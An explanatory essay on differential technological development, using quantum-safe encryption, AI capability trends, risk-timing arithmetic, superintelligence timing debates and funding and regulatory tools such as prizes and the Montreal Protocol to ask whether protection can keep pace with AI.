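# Differential technological development: can protection keep pace with AI?

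## What does it mean for protection to keep pace with a technology?

Differential technological development is a strategy for reducing the dangers of new technology by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Its supporters want protective inventions to come early and hazardous ones late, so that defences are in place when the danger appears. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in 2002, and much of the current interest in it concerns artificial intelligence. The ongoing replacement of the world's encryption shows on a smaller scale how the strategy works and how long it takes.

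Online banking, messaging apps and software updates all depend on public-key cryptography. It lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets a publisher sign a file so that the recipient can check its origin. A conventional computer would need thousands of years to break it. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which calculates with quantum particles instead of ordinary bits, could do so in hours, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI* (2026). As far as anyone knows, no such computer exists yet. Some experts see a significant chance that one will exist between 2029 and 2031, and many expect one sometime in the 2030s, according to National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue*.

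Quantum computers put encrypted data at risk before they exist, because anyone who can tap a line today can store the traffic and decrypt it years later, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Upgrading the encryption afterwards doesn't protect traffic that has already been copied. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* reports that Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told congressional staff in November that governments tend to pay for security after an incident, and that doing so with quantum computers means losing. Suppose a quantum computer that can break current encryption arrives in 2035, and a hospital must keep its records private for ten years and needs ten years to change its systems over. The last record under the old encryption must then date from 2025 at the latest, so the changeover should have begun in 2015.

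The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for quantum-resistant algorithms in 2016, as Caballar recounts in *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* (2026), and published its first standards in August 2024. Earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). The US government's most sensitive civilian systems must use the new methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031, and NIST will disallow the old methods after 2035. Parts of the internet have moved faster. Cloudflare says that it carries about a quarter of internet traffic and that 73% of the human traffic on its network already has the new protection. A company of that size can change a default for many users at once, whereas the owner of an old device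 has to wait for the vendor to update it.

AI has made the matter more urgent, because the strongest models now tackle hard mathematics. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, announced a quantum algorithm that lowered its long-term confidence in two of the new standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assesses research in the field, judged the attack far from practical in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), because it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. The group recommended continuing the transition, since far smaller quantum computers would break today's encryption, and building systems in which one scheme can quickly replace another. Two days later the US National Security Agency called the AI companies' discoveries a "significant threat", while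 its joint statement with two other agencies denied an "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two statements can both be true, since a defence that was adequate when NIST adopted it may need replacing before everyone has installed it.

### The idea and its history

Differential technological development means influencing the relative timing of technologies so that those that reduce a risk arrive before those that raise it. It does not require stopping the risky technology for good. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* counts quantum-safe encryption as a clear example of the strategy. If encryption changes early enough, quantum computers may arrive on schedule and do little harm to anyone's secrets.

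Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that lessen the hazards of others. He doubted that bans would be enough, because somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, and for some technologies a single breach could be fatal to everyone. But he argued that governments can still affect how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. For example, molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical means of building self-replicating machines the size of bacteria, and he wrote that defences against such machines should be in place before many independent powers could build them. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to be developed sooner, and biological weapons as late as possible. He also wanted to hasten superintelligent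 AI, which he thought was dangerous but expected to help with the other dangers.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied the concept to AI, focusing on when advanced AI arrives relative to other technologies. Sandberg credits that book with first stating the concept, but the 2002 paper already contains both the name and the argument.

Policy researchers now use the restatement of the concept by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) in *Differential technology development*, a preprint they revised in December 2023. In the post announcing it, they said the concept had been widely discussed within a limited community and that they wanted to reach researchers and policymakers outside it. They offer it as one way to think about governing innovation, to use alongside others. It depends on people being able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives, and they conclude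 that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, Sandbrink et al. (2024), *Risk-sensitive innovation*, keeps the argument but drops the old name. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a related programme that emphasises speeding up protection.

Sandbrink and colleagues sort protective technologies into three kinds:

- A **safety technology** modifies a risky technology to make it less harmful. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a coded lock on nuclear weapons that dates from the 1960s.
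- A **defensive technology** reduces the harm that a risky technology can do without changing that technology. Quantum-safe encryption belongs here, since it alters nothing about quantum computers.
- A **substitute technology** gives the same benefit at less risk, as the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals do.

The line between defensive technologies and modifications isn't always clear. Sandberg classes seat belts and airbags as defensive technologies because the basic car stays the same, but a car designer could reasonably call them modifications. His nuclear example also shows why protection shouldn't be dated from its invention. The military resented the locks on nuclear weapons, their introduction lagged for many years after the order to fit them, and the codes may have been all zeros.

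### Where society can intervene

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) work backwards from harm to describe a chain of five steps. Somebody develops an AI capability. It diffuses, meaning it becomes available to various users. One of them uses it in a way that could cause harm. An initial harm follows, which leads to a wider impact on lives, money or security.

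Their running example is a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails, messages that aim to trick a company's staff into giving up access. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact comes later, for instance when a foreign state buys an arms manufacturer's secrets from the criminal and copies the weapon. Society can intervene just before each step:

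| Step in the chain | Intervention before it | Example in the phishing case |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Development intervention | Make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | Diffusion intervention | Release the model in stages, or only through a service that the developer controls |
| Use | Avoidance | Make it harder for criminals to find staff names and contact details |
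| Initial harm | Defence | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, require a colleague's approval for sensitive files |
| Impact | Remedy | Keep false and misleading documents on the servers |

The first two interventions, which Bernardi and colleagues call capability-modifying, change what AI exists and who has it. The other three are forms of adaptation, which reduces the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

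Bernardi and colleagues want both, but they expect capability-modifying measures to weaken with time. The computing needed to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. More developers make it more likely that one of them will release a model without safeguards, and small teams with access to a model's parameters can cheaply remove many safeguards. Restrictions also block good uses. A model that refuses questions about viruses may hinder a bioterrorist, but it will also hinder students and medical researchers. Much of the benefit of controls on development and release therefore comes during the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide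 availability.

The two sets of terms only partly overlap. Training a model to refuse is a safety technology and acts on development. A defensive technology can act at any of the last three steps. For example, a phishing filter prevents the initial harm, while a hospital's backup generator limits the damage after an attack on the grid. Many adaptations, such as rerunning an election after proof of manipulation, are not technologies. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as illustrations and make no claim about the merits of any one. The framework is good for finding gaps in protection, but it gives no estimate of how much harm a measure would prevent.

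### Why pace is the difficulty

Adaptation is a cycle in which people identify a risk, find and assess a response, put it into practice, measure whether it works, and start again as the technology changes. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to carry out this cycle. They note that societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects. They warn that AI may create new problems faster than institutions can respond, and that even a short lapse may cause some permanent damage.

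The usual measure of AI progress is the time horizon, estimated by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic reported a doubling "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

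A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. It is harder to say whether the trend has continued, because the newest models are at the limit of what METR can reliably measure. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was already "at least 16 hours".

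Protective measures advance more slowly. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law and bring it into force would see that sixty-fourfold growth in the meantime, if the trend held. Building owners mostly improve ventilation when they refit. A government that wants a stockpile of masks or vaccines has to find the money and the manufacturers, then renew the stock as it expires. Upgrading encryption ought to be easier, because much of the work is in software, the threat is specific, and experts saw it coming long in advance, but it is still taking most of two decades.

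The two speeds measure different things, however. A model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and defenders can use it too. Comparing speeds shows why protection might fall behind, but we need to measure harm to tell whether it has.

### The test

Protection keeps pace with a technology, in the sense that applies from here on, when expected harm does not rise as capability rises. Expected harm is the average over all the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For deliberate attacks a simple version is

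H = N × p × L

where N is the number of attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the average loss when one does. (For accidents, N can stand for the number of risky uses.) The three kinds of adaptation fit this formula neatly: avoidance lowers N, defence lowers p and remedy lowers L.

A bank that faces 1,000 phishing campaigns a year expects to lose $2 million if 2% of them succeed and each success costs it $100,000. If AI raises the number of campaigns to 8,000, the bank can keep its expected loss at $2 million by cutting the success rate to 0.25%. It can also do so by halving the success rate to 1% and improving recovery enough to cut the average loss per successful campaign to $25,000. Protection can therefore keep pace even when the number of attempted attacks grows a great deal, so a headline about record numbers of attacks is not enough to tell whether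 it has.

A year without a disaster doesn't show that protection is keeping pace. Suppose a new capability raises the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people from zero to one in a thousand. Expected deaths rise by 1,000 a year, but most decades would pass without such a disaster. For rare and very large harms, past losses are weak evidence of the risk, so testing whether expected harm is rising has to rely on uncertain estimates of the harm's probability and size from exercises, experiments and models. This test is also lenient where harm is irreversible. A constant 1% yearly chance of catastrophe would pass it, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe over a century would be about 63%. Protection against irreversible harms therefore has to reduce the expected harm.

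## Why would the order in which technologies arrive change the risk?

A yearly risk of catastrophe lasts from the arrival of the danger until the arrival of the protection against it. The argument for changing the order of inventions runs as follows:

1. If a dangerous technology is possible, somebody will probably develop it eventually.
2. People can still change when it arrives relative to the protection against it.
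3. The risk of catastrophe accumulates for as long as the danger exists without its protection.
4. Therefore people can lower the total risk by advancing the protection or delaying the danger, even if humanity ends up inventing both.

### Are dangerous inventions inevitable?

The claim that somebody will eventually develop the dangerous technology is a mild form of the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom stated in full in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to the conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. On this view, funding affects when a capability arrives but not whether it does. If nobody funds the direct route, researchers may find an indirect one, or better instruments and general knowledge may make the direct route so easy that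 a tiny effort succeeds.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but out of reach however long people tried, or people might never develop something they could have developed. Sandberg adds that there are far more possible machines than anyone could build, but he thinks this hardly matters compared with whether a civilisation can obtain a significant capability when somebody, perhaps only one person, wants it. He reviewed past attempts to ban technologies and found that none worked completely. Bans worked best where the technology needed large, visible facilities or where few people wanted it, as with human cloning. They worked badly where the technology was cheap and portable, as the US government found when it tried to restrict exports of encryption software in the 1990s.

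The argument doesn't need the conjecture to be strictly true. A ban that kept a danger away for good would be better than any reordering. The conjecture also applies to protection. If an effective defence is possible, it will arrive eventually and end the dangerous period. If no defence is possible, none can be developed sooner. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a possible case, in which even a very capable AI model of proteins can't easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one.

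### Can people change the order?

Nobody could have made a telescope before clear glass, or a telegraph before electricity. But many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, so Sandberg argues that their order is largely accidental. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented the massive epidemics in the New World. Chinese records document inoculation against smallpox in 1549. He also imagines space rockets arriving before nuclear weapons, so that humanity might have had settlements beyond Earth before it could destroy itself. This example is less plausible, because a colony that can survive alone requires much more than rockets.

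The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could speed up the good technologies and hold back the bad. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes his 1955 essay, in which he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought that military secrecy works for perhaps five years, and that any division into useful and harmful subjects would break down within ten. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, replies that a few years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society. That is true only if people can recognise a protective technology in advance, and it depends on how much risk those few years carry.

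### What a shorter gap is worth

Here is an invented example. A new technology brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and a protection that removes the risk completely arrives ten years later. The chance of getting through one year is 0.99 and the chance of getting through all ten is 0.99^10, so the total risk is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

| Change to the timetable | Gap | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
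| None | 10 years | 9.6% |
| Protection arrives four years earlier | 6 years | 5.9% |
| Danger arrives four years later | 6 years | 5.9% |
| Both arrive four years earlier | 10 years | 9.6% |
| Faster research halves the gap | 5 years | 4.9% |

Four years of reordering, less than von Neumann allowed for, removes more than a third of the risk, while moving both dates forward by four years leaves it unchanged. Bostrom likewise wrote in 2002 that developments that advance attack and defence equally are "neutral" for security, unless a responsible country makes them and so increases its lead. A general acceleration helps only if it shortens the gap between the danger and the defence. Bostrom wanted superintelligent AI early partly because he expected it to speed up nanotechnology so much that defences would follow the first dangerous machines more quickly.

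Bringing protection forward and delaying the danger by the same number of years reduce the total risk equally only if the yearly risk is constant. If the risk instead starts at 0.2% in the first year and rises by 0.2 percentage points a year to 2% in the tenth, because more people gain the skill and equipment to misuse the technology, the total over the ten years is about 10.5%. Protection that arrives four years earlier removes the four riskiest years and leaves 4.1%. Delaying the danger by four years removes only the four least risky years and leaves 8.7%, if the skill and equipment keep spreading during the delay. Delay also postpones any good the technology would have done.

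### Risks that build up and risks that come all at once

In the example, the risk builds up each year that the world stays in a vulnerable state. Bostrom (2014) calls this a state risk. Nuclear war and asteroid strikes are state risks. A step risk comes with a single transition and doesn't grow with time afterwards. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligent AI as a step risk. Catastrophe follows soon after if the transition goes badly, but if it goes well, the AI could remove most other risks.

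Protection against a state risk still helps if it arrives late. If it would otherwise have taken ten years and arrives after five, it prevents about half of the harm over those ten years. Protection against a step risk has to be ready by the time the transition happens, because it prevents nothing if it arrives after a fatal one.

The distinction between state and step risks can support either haste or delay. Another year without superintelligence lowers the step risk by giving safety researchers more time, but it also exposes the world to another year of state risks that a well-behaved superintelligence might have ended. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He also guessed that each year of research would cut that chance by one percentage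 point. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards add only about 0.0001% a year, far too little to justify hurrying.

McAleese estimates that haste becomes safer than delay when a year of waiting adds more than about 1% of risk from other sources. Multiplying the chances of survival, instead of adding up the risks, puts the threshold nearer 2%. Under his assumptions, humanity has a 50% chance of survival without a delay. With a year's delay, it has a 51% chance multiplied by the chance of surviving the extra year, which is better unless that year carries a risk of about 2% or more. McAleese calls his inputs very uncertain. If research cut the step risk by only a tenth of a percentage point a year, the threshold would fall to about 0.2%.

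Bostrom has given different answers to this question. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence early. By his 2014 book he judged the state risks to be low relative to the step risk from AI, which is a big reason he thought fast progress in computer hardware undesirable, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion post from an online reading group. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people now alive. All of them will die without some great advance in medicine, so he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On many of his assumptions, they do best if developers reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it in full. He warns in the introduction that he has left out the perspective of minimising existential risk, which would matter to an overall judgement.

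Others want a longer delay. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom has in mind, but at 58 he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. The disagreement is partly about the size of the step risk and partly about whose interests count. Each year of delay is a large part of the time that people now alive have left, but a few years matter very little next to the chance of losing everything for someone who counts all future generations equally.

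### The head start of large organisations

New technology is usually expensive, so rich organisations get it first, whereas the examples so far treat it as arriving for everybody at once. At its peak, the project to build the atomic bomb employed about one in a thousand American workers, and no group other than a state has ever built such a bomb. Clancy reasons that most people don't want to hurt others, so groups that do are usually small and have to wait longer for new tools. He concludes that faster science favours protection, even if science produces many more dangerous capabilities than safe ones.

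In his model, the stock of technological capabilities grows at a rate g each year. A share s of them is safe and a share o is offensive. Large organisations can use each new capability at once, and small ones get it T years later. If large organisations have A capabilities, small ones therefore have a = A/(1 + g)^T. Assume that only small organisations attack. The ratio of safe capabilities in the hands of large organisations to offensive ones in the hands of small organisations is then

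sA / oa = (s/o) × (1 + g)^T

When growth is faster, a lead of the same number of years includes more new capabilities. At 2% annual growth, an organisation with a 20-year lead has 49% more capabilities than its pursuers.

AI may give some of that lead away, for instance by guiding an amateur through work that used to take a team of specialists. Let x be the share of the lead that small organisations gain in this way. They now have a + x(A − a) capabilities. Replacing a with A/(1 + g)^T and cancelling A gives

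ratio = (s/o) / [(1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x]

Clancy's paper prints the final x as a 1. That must be a slip, because when x is zero the formula should reduce to the earlier one. With a 20-year lead and equal shares of safe and offensive capabilities, the ratio comes out as follows:

| Share of the lead that AI gives away | Ratio at 2% growth | Ratio at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1.49 | 2.19 |
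| x = 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| x = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 2% growth, if the defenders lose half of their lead, their advantage falls by about 60%. Faster science restores some of it, but at x = 0.5 the ratio cannot rise above 2 at any rate of growth. Once AI eliminates the whole lead, the speed of science makes no difference.

The model usefully corrects the simple picture by showing that who has a technology can matter as much as whether it exists, but it measures danger poorly. It counts all capabilities equally, although one weapon in the wrong hands may be enough for a catastrophe. Faster science increases the number of weapons available to small groups even as the ratio improves, and the improvement lasts only as long as the faster growth does. The model also leaves out attacks by states on each other. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* adds that a leader's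 advantage may disappear when a field approaches a performance ceiling. The outcome then depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence.

### Growing rich enough to pay for safety

Another argument for haste comes from the economics of growth. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a model, later developed with Philip Trammell, in which growth makes the world more dangerous but also makes people more willing to pay for protection. In Clancy's summary of the 2020 version, inventors can work on either ordinary technology or safety technology. Other things being equal, a larger economy carries a larger yearly risk of existential catastrophe. But as people get richer, they shift their effort towards safety, and if they shift far enough, the risk falls.

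As people get richer, they will give up a larger share of their income for safety, because extra consumption matters less and less to them while staying alive matters at least as much as before. On the scale Clancy uses for his own estimates, a year of healthy life is worth 2 units at today's income and about 4.3 units at ten times that income, whereas a 1% rise in income is worth about 0.01 units at either level. A person would therefore give up 0.2% of today's income to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying this year, but 0.43% of an income ten times as large. If their income rose from $50,000 to $500,000 a year, the amount would rise from $100 to about $2,150. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than this scale assumes, the shift to safety is stronger.

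Faster economic growth could lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. Suppose a society will be rich enough to protect itself in 40 years and faces a 0.5% chance of destruction each year until then. Its total risk is 18%. If it grows twice as fast, it gets there in 20 years and the total risk falls to 9.5%. Faster growth may also make each year more dangerous, but the yearly risk would have to double to cancel the gain.

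The result requires that money can buy safety, and that safety spending can outpace the dangers that growth brings. It also requires someone to spend as much on safety as it is worth to everyone combined. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that lower existential risk is a global public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so markets may provide too little. The argument also concerns state risks, whereas reaching a dangerous transition sooner doesn't make it safer unless preparations speed up as well.

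Some evidence suggests that rich countries shift towards safety. Clancy lists a growing share of research devoted to health, a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules, and more research on alternative energy. These are correlations, and they mostly concern illness and pollution, which people can see around them. People's willingness to pay for cleaner air is weak evidence that they would pay for protection against something that has never happened.

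Forecasts offer weaker support. Clancy used a forecasting tournament to estimate the yearly chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity, excluding futures in which AI transforms the world or something else destroys it. The biosecurity specialists' answers imply 0.18% a year up to 2030, 0.41% from then until 2050 and 0.13% for the rest of the century. Generalists with good forecasting records gave much lower figures, with a smaller rise and fall. We would expect this pattern if protection eventually catches up. But only 14 specialists took part, and nobody knows how much of the later decline they attributed to better protection.

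### When the cure needs the poison

One objection is that people often can't develop protection against a danger until it exists. Vaccine developers need to know the pathogen, and researchers can't test safeguards for a powerful AI system without something like that system. In such cases, delaying the danger also delays the protection, so the gap between them stays the same.

Some protections can be developed before the threat exists. Quantum-safe encryption is one example, and protective suits work against germs that nobody has made yet. Other defences can be invented after the danger, as long as they are in place before it spreads. For example, a laboratory can hold a poison while it develops the antidote, provided it can keep the poison contained.

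The order in which technologies arrive affects when a delay is most useful. McAleese expects safety research to become more relevant as superintelligence approaches, because researchers will be surer which techniques it will use and can experiment on models that more closely resemble it. If he is right, a year's pause just before deployment would help more than a year's pause long before. The brief pause Bostrom described in 2026 would come just before deployment. It would work only if the developer can keep the system contained and its rivals are not about to deploy their own.

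### When protective research speeds up the danger

Well-meant research can also produce dangerous technology. Bostrom recounts that Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work openly, although scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier.

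A project with this kind of side effect can still reduce the total risk. In the ten-year example, research that brings the protection forward by four years and the danger forward by one shortens the gap to seven years, and the total risk falls from 9.6% to 6.8%. If the same research brought the danger forward by five years, the gap would grow to eleven years and the risk would rise to 10.5%.

Clancy worked through a harder case, in which better science starts a dangerous period one year sooner but makes every year of it slightly safer. He found that the yearly risk of extinction has to fall by about 2% for the earlier start to be worthwhile. In his model, something else, such as transformative AI, has roughly a 2% chance of ending the dangerous period each year, so the period lasts about 50 years on average. The risk in each of those years therefore has to fall by about one-fiftieth to offset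 the extra year. He estimates that an ordinary year of science lowers ordinary mortality by only 0.26%. Research that brings the danger closer would need to be nearly eight times as effective as that, which is a plausible aim for work directed at a specific threat but not for science in general.

Protective research can also change what people are willing to do. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that spreading AI safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers can be expected to accept larger gambles than would be good for humanity. For example, a developer might refuse to release a system with a 20% chance of catastrophe but accept a 10% chance. If safety research halved the risk, the developer would release the system now instead of waiting.

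## Can protective technologies be recognised in advance and brought forward?

A funder who wants to bring protective technologies forward must first identify them. Inventors and officials have got this badly wrong. When the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim answered, "No, it will make war impossible." Sandberg retells the exchange and notes that people have made similar false claims about many other weapons.

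Soviet officials made the opposite mistake with Pyotr Ufimtsev's work in the 1960s on surfaces that don't reflect radar. They told him it had no significant military or economic value, and military censors saw no reason to keep it out of the open literature. American engineers translated his book and used it in the US stealth bomber project.

Maxim knew what his gun did to soldiers, but he misjudged how governments would respond to it, which is much harder to predict. The Soviet officials missed a direct use of work available to them, so expertise in a field doesn't guarantee that people will recognise its uses.

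### When foresight works

Sandberg, whose chapter draws on his preprint with Sandbrink and colleagues, thinks people can sometimes foresee harm well enough to act on it, for example when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so people could predict the destructive power of nuclear weapons long before anyone built one. Research that makes a dangerous pathogen spread more easily carries an equally obvious risk of accident and misuse.

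Foresight is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, because people can extrapolate from the current version. The cost of reading DNA has fallen so steadily that Sandberg expects it to become almost impossible to keep a genome private. Slow or controlled diffusion helps too. Cars spread slowly enough for people to see how they caused deaths and to invent safety features in response.

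AI only partly meets these conditions. Its progress has been fairly smooth on many measures, and Sandberg thought it very foreseeable that language models would enable new scams. But he also warns that general-purpose technologies have unpredictable effects, many of them both good and bad, and AI spreads much faster than cars did. People who disagree about whether AI is good on balance often agree on what would make it safer, so a funder doesn't have to settle that question.

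Waiting for more evidence can make a technology harder to control. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described this problem as part of a "dilemma of control". Early on, people can still change a technology, but they can't predict its social effects. Once the effects are apparent, the technology is often too embedded in society and the economy to control easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by then the technology has gained supporters with an interest in keeping it. Collingridge preferred technologies that people can still correct after a mistake, rather than relying on better prediction.

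Protective technology partly avoids the dilemma, because a defence can work without changes to the technology that causes the danger. But it can still come too late. Security engineers say that security should be "built in, not bolt-on", and Sandberg observes that safety technologies are often ineffective when people add them late in a project.

### Which problems research can solve

Research may not produce an invention even if everybody agrees that it would be protective. In a December 2008 *Nature* article, the policy scholars Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for finding social problems that research is likely to make rapid progress on. Their main examples were preventing disease with vaccines, which satisfies all three rules, and teaching children to read, which doesn't. The comparison below is based on ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*.

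| Rule | Vaccines | Teaching reading |
|---|---|---|
| The technology itself largely connects the problem to its solution | A vaccine handles almost every important variable, so it works even in a dysfunctional health system | Much depends on training, incentives and organisation |
| People can judge the effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria | Effectiveness is hard to dispute | No method has won lasting or widespread acceptance |
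| Research improves a standard technical core that already exists | Researchers have improved vaccines for more than two centuries | No comparably effective core exists |

Vaccines have advanced over the long term despite moral and practical opposition since their earliest use. Hill notes in *Three rules for technological fixes* that the best way to teach reading, by contrast, depends heavily on context.

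Sarewitz and Nelson want governments to keep working on problems that fail the rules, but they want the research described honestly, as a long-term search for knowledge with a significant chance of failure. This is a difficulty for a strategy that depends on timing, because a government can't count on a protection arriving before a danger if nobody knows what the protection would look like or how to tell whether it works.

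### Speeding protection up

Large sums of money can make a technology arrive sooner. Sandberg estimates that concentrated effort brought forward the atomic bomb and the moon landing by at least a decade each. He also calls them bad examples, because national rivalry drove both and each used a noticeable part of a superpower's budget. Smaller sums achieve the most in neglected fields, where researchers often learn the most from the first studies. For the same reason, Sandberg considers it a good sign when a protective technology is unglamorous.

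**Research grants** pay for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and they suit research whose eventual use is unclear. According to IFP, a US think tank, the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 rested on decades of work, much of it by researchers whose main target wasn't coronaviruses. Nobody could have ordered that work as a defence against COVID-19, because the disease didn't exist yet.

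Prizes pay only for success. Suppose a new vaccine would cost $300 million to develop and has a one-in-four chance of working. A grant-maker spends the $300 million whether or not the vaccine works. A $1.2 billion prize has the same expected cost, since the funder has only a one-in-four chance of paying it, and a company would just break even on average. The funder doesn't have to guess which team will succeed but must define success in advance, so prizes work best where success can be judged by clear criteria, as Sarewitz and Nelson's rule requires. The company also needs enough money to cover development before it can win.

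**Purchase commitments** reward delivery as well as invention. The government could promise to buy 100 million doses at $12 above the cost of making each one, instead of offering a prize. The company would earn the same $1.2 billion, but only by manufacturing the vaccine on a large scale. This matters for products that protect against a threat that hasn't appeared yet, because they may have no other customers.

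Large purchases can also make a technology cheaper. Solar power is a substitute technology, and for solar panels the price per module has dropped by about 20% with every doubling of the cumulative volume shipped, a pattern known as Swanson's law. After n doublings the price is

P = P₀ × 0.8^n

A panel that starts at $100 therefore costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $51 after three. By then manufacturers have shipped eight times the original volume. The early doublings require the fewest panels. If the world has installed one unit, the first doubling requires one more and the third requires four more. So a government that buys early can speed up the fall in price with far fewer panels than one that buys late.

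The curve alone doesn't show how much of the fall in price the purchases caused, because cheaper panels also sell better. Sandberg lists other contributors, including redesign, standardisation and improvements in related products. The pattern is typical of manufactured goods, so we might expect something similar for masks or air filters, but we have less reason to expect it for a treaty inspection system.

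### How substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals arrived

**Regulation** can create a market without the government buying anything. Chlorofluorocarbons were industrial chemicals that destroyed the stratospheric ozone that shields people from solar radiation. In 1987, high-income countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase them out. Within a decade, production and consumption had fallen by more than 80%.

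In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (2023), the economist Eugenie Dugoua tested the common account that phasing out CFCs was easy because industry already had substitutes. She took 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs and compared them with molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. She found that after the Montreal Protocol, there were five times as many patents on the substitutes, and six times as many scientific articles about them, as the comparison implied.

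Dugoua concludes that the treaty triggered almost all the science and innovation on substitutes. As the substitutes became cheaper, governments could agree to stricter limits, which encouraged further work. The substitutes therefore arrived in time largely because governments restricted the harmful chemicals before replacements were ready. Her result depends on the two groups of molecules being otherwise comparable, and patents measure inventive activity better than usefulness. But increases this large would be hard to explain if the work had already been done before the treaty.

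CFCs were also a favourable case because replacing the chemical directly removed the cause of the harm, and companies already made and sold products for the same uses. A rule requiring a "safe" AI system gives companies a much vaguer target.

### Slowing the danger down

Large facilities and low demand make a ban easier to keep, and Sandberg finds that a single point of decision and enforcement also helps. Bans tend to fail when people have strong incentives to get the technology or when many regulators, developers and customers are involved.

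In two of his cases, the restrictions mostly held. States agreed in 1995 to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people, and the agreement came into force in 1998. The Red Cross said this was the first time since 1868 that a weapon of military interest had been banned before anyone used it on a battlefield. Few states seem to have wanted such weapons, though some have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment. The other case is online gambling in the United States, where a 2006 law stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites but did not ban the gambling itself. Some gamblers evaded the restriction, but it held back the market aimed at Americans for years because nearly all the money had to pass through a few kinds of firm.

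Bans on recreational drugs have done much worse. Production and use remain widespread after decades of worldwide effort, and criminals have devised new methods of synthesis and new drugs that fall outside the legal definitions. A 1996 US amendment that barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos also had limited effect. The restriction covered most work on embryonic stem cells, but private funders continued to support the research, some states offered money to stop researchers leaving, and the field survived.

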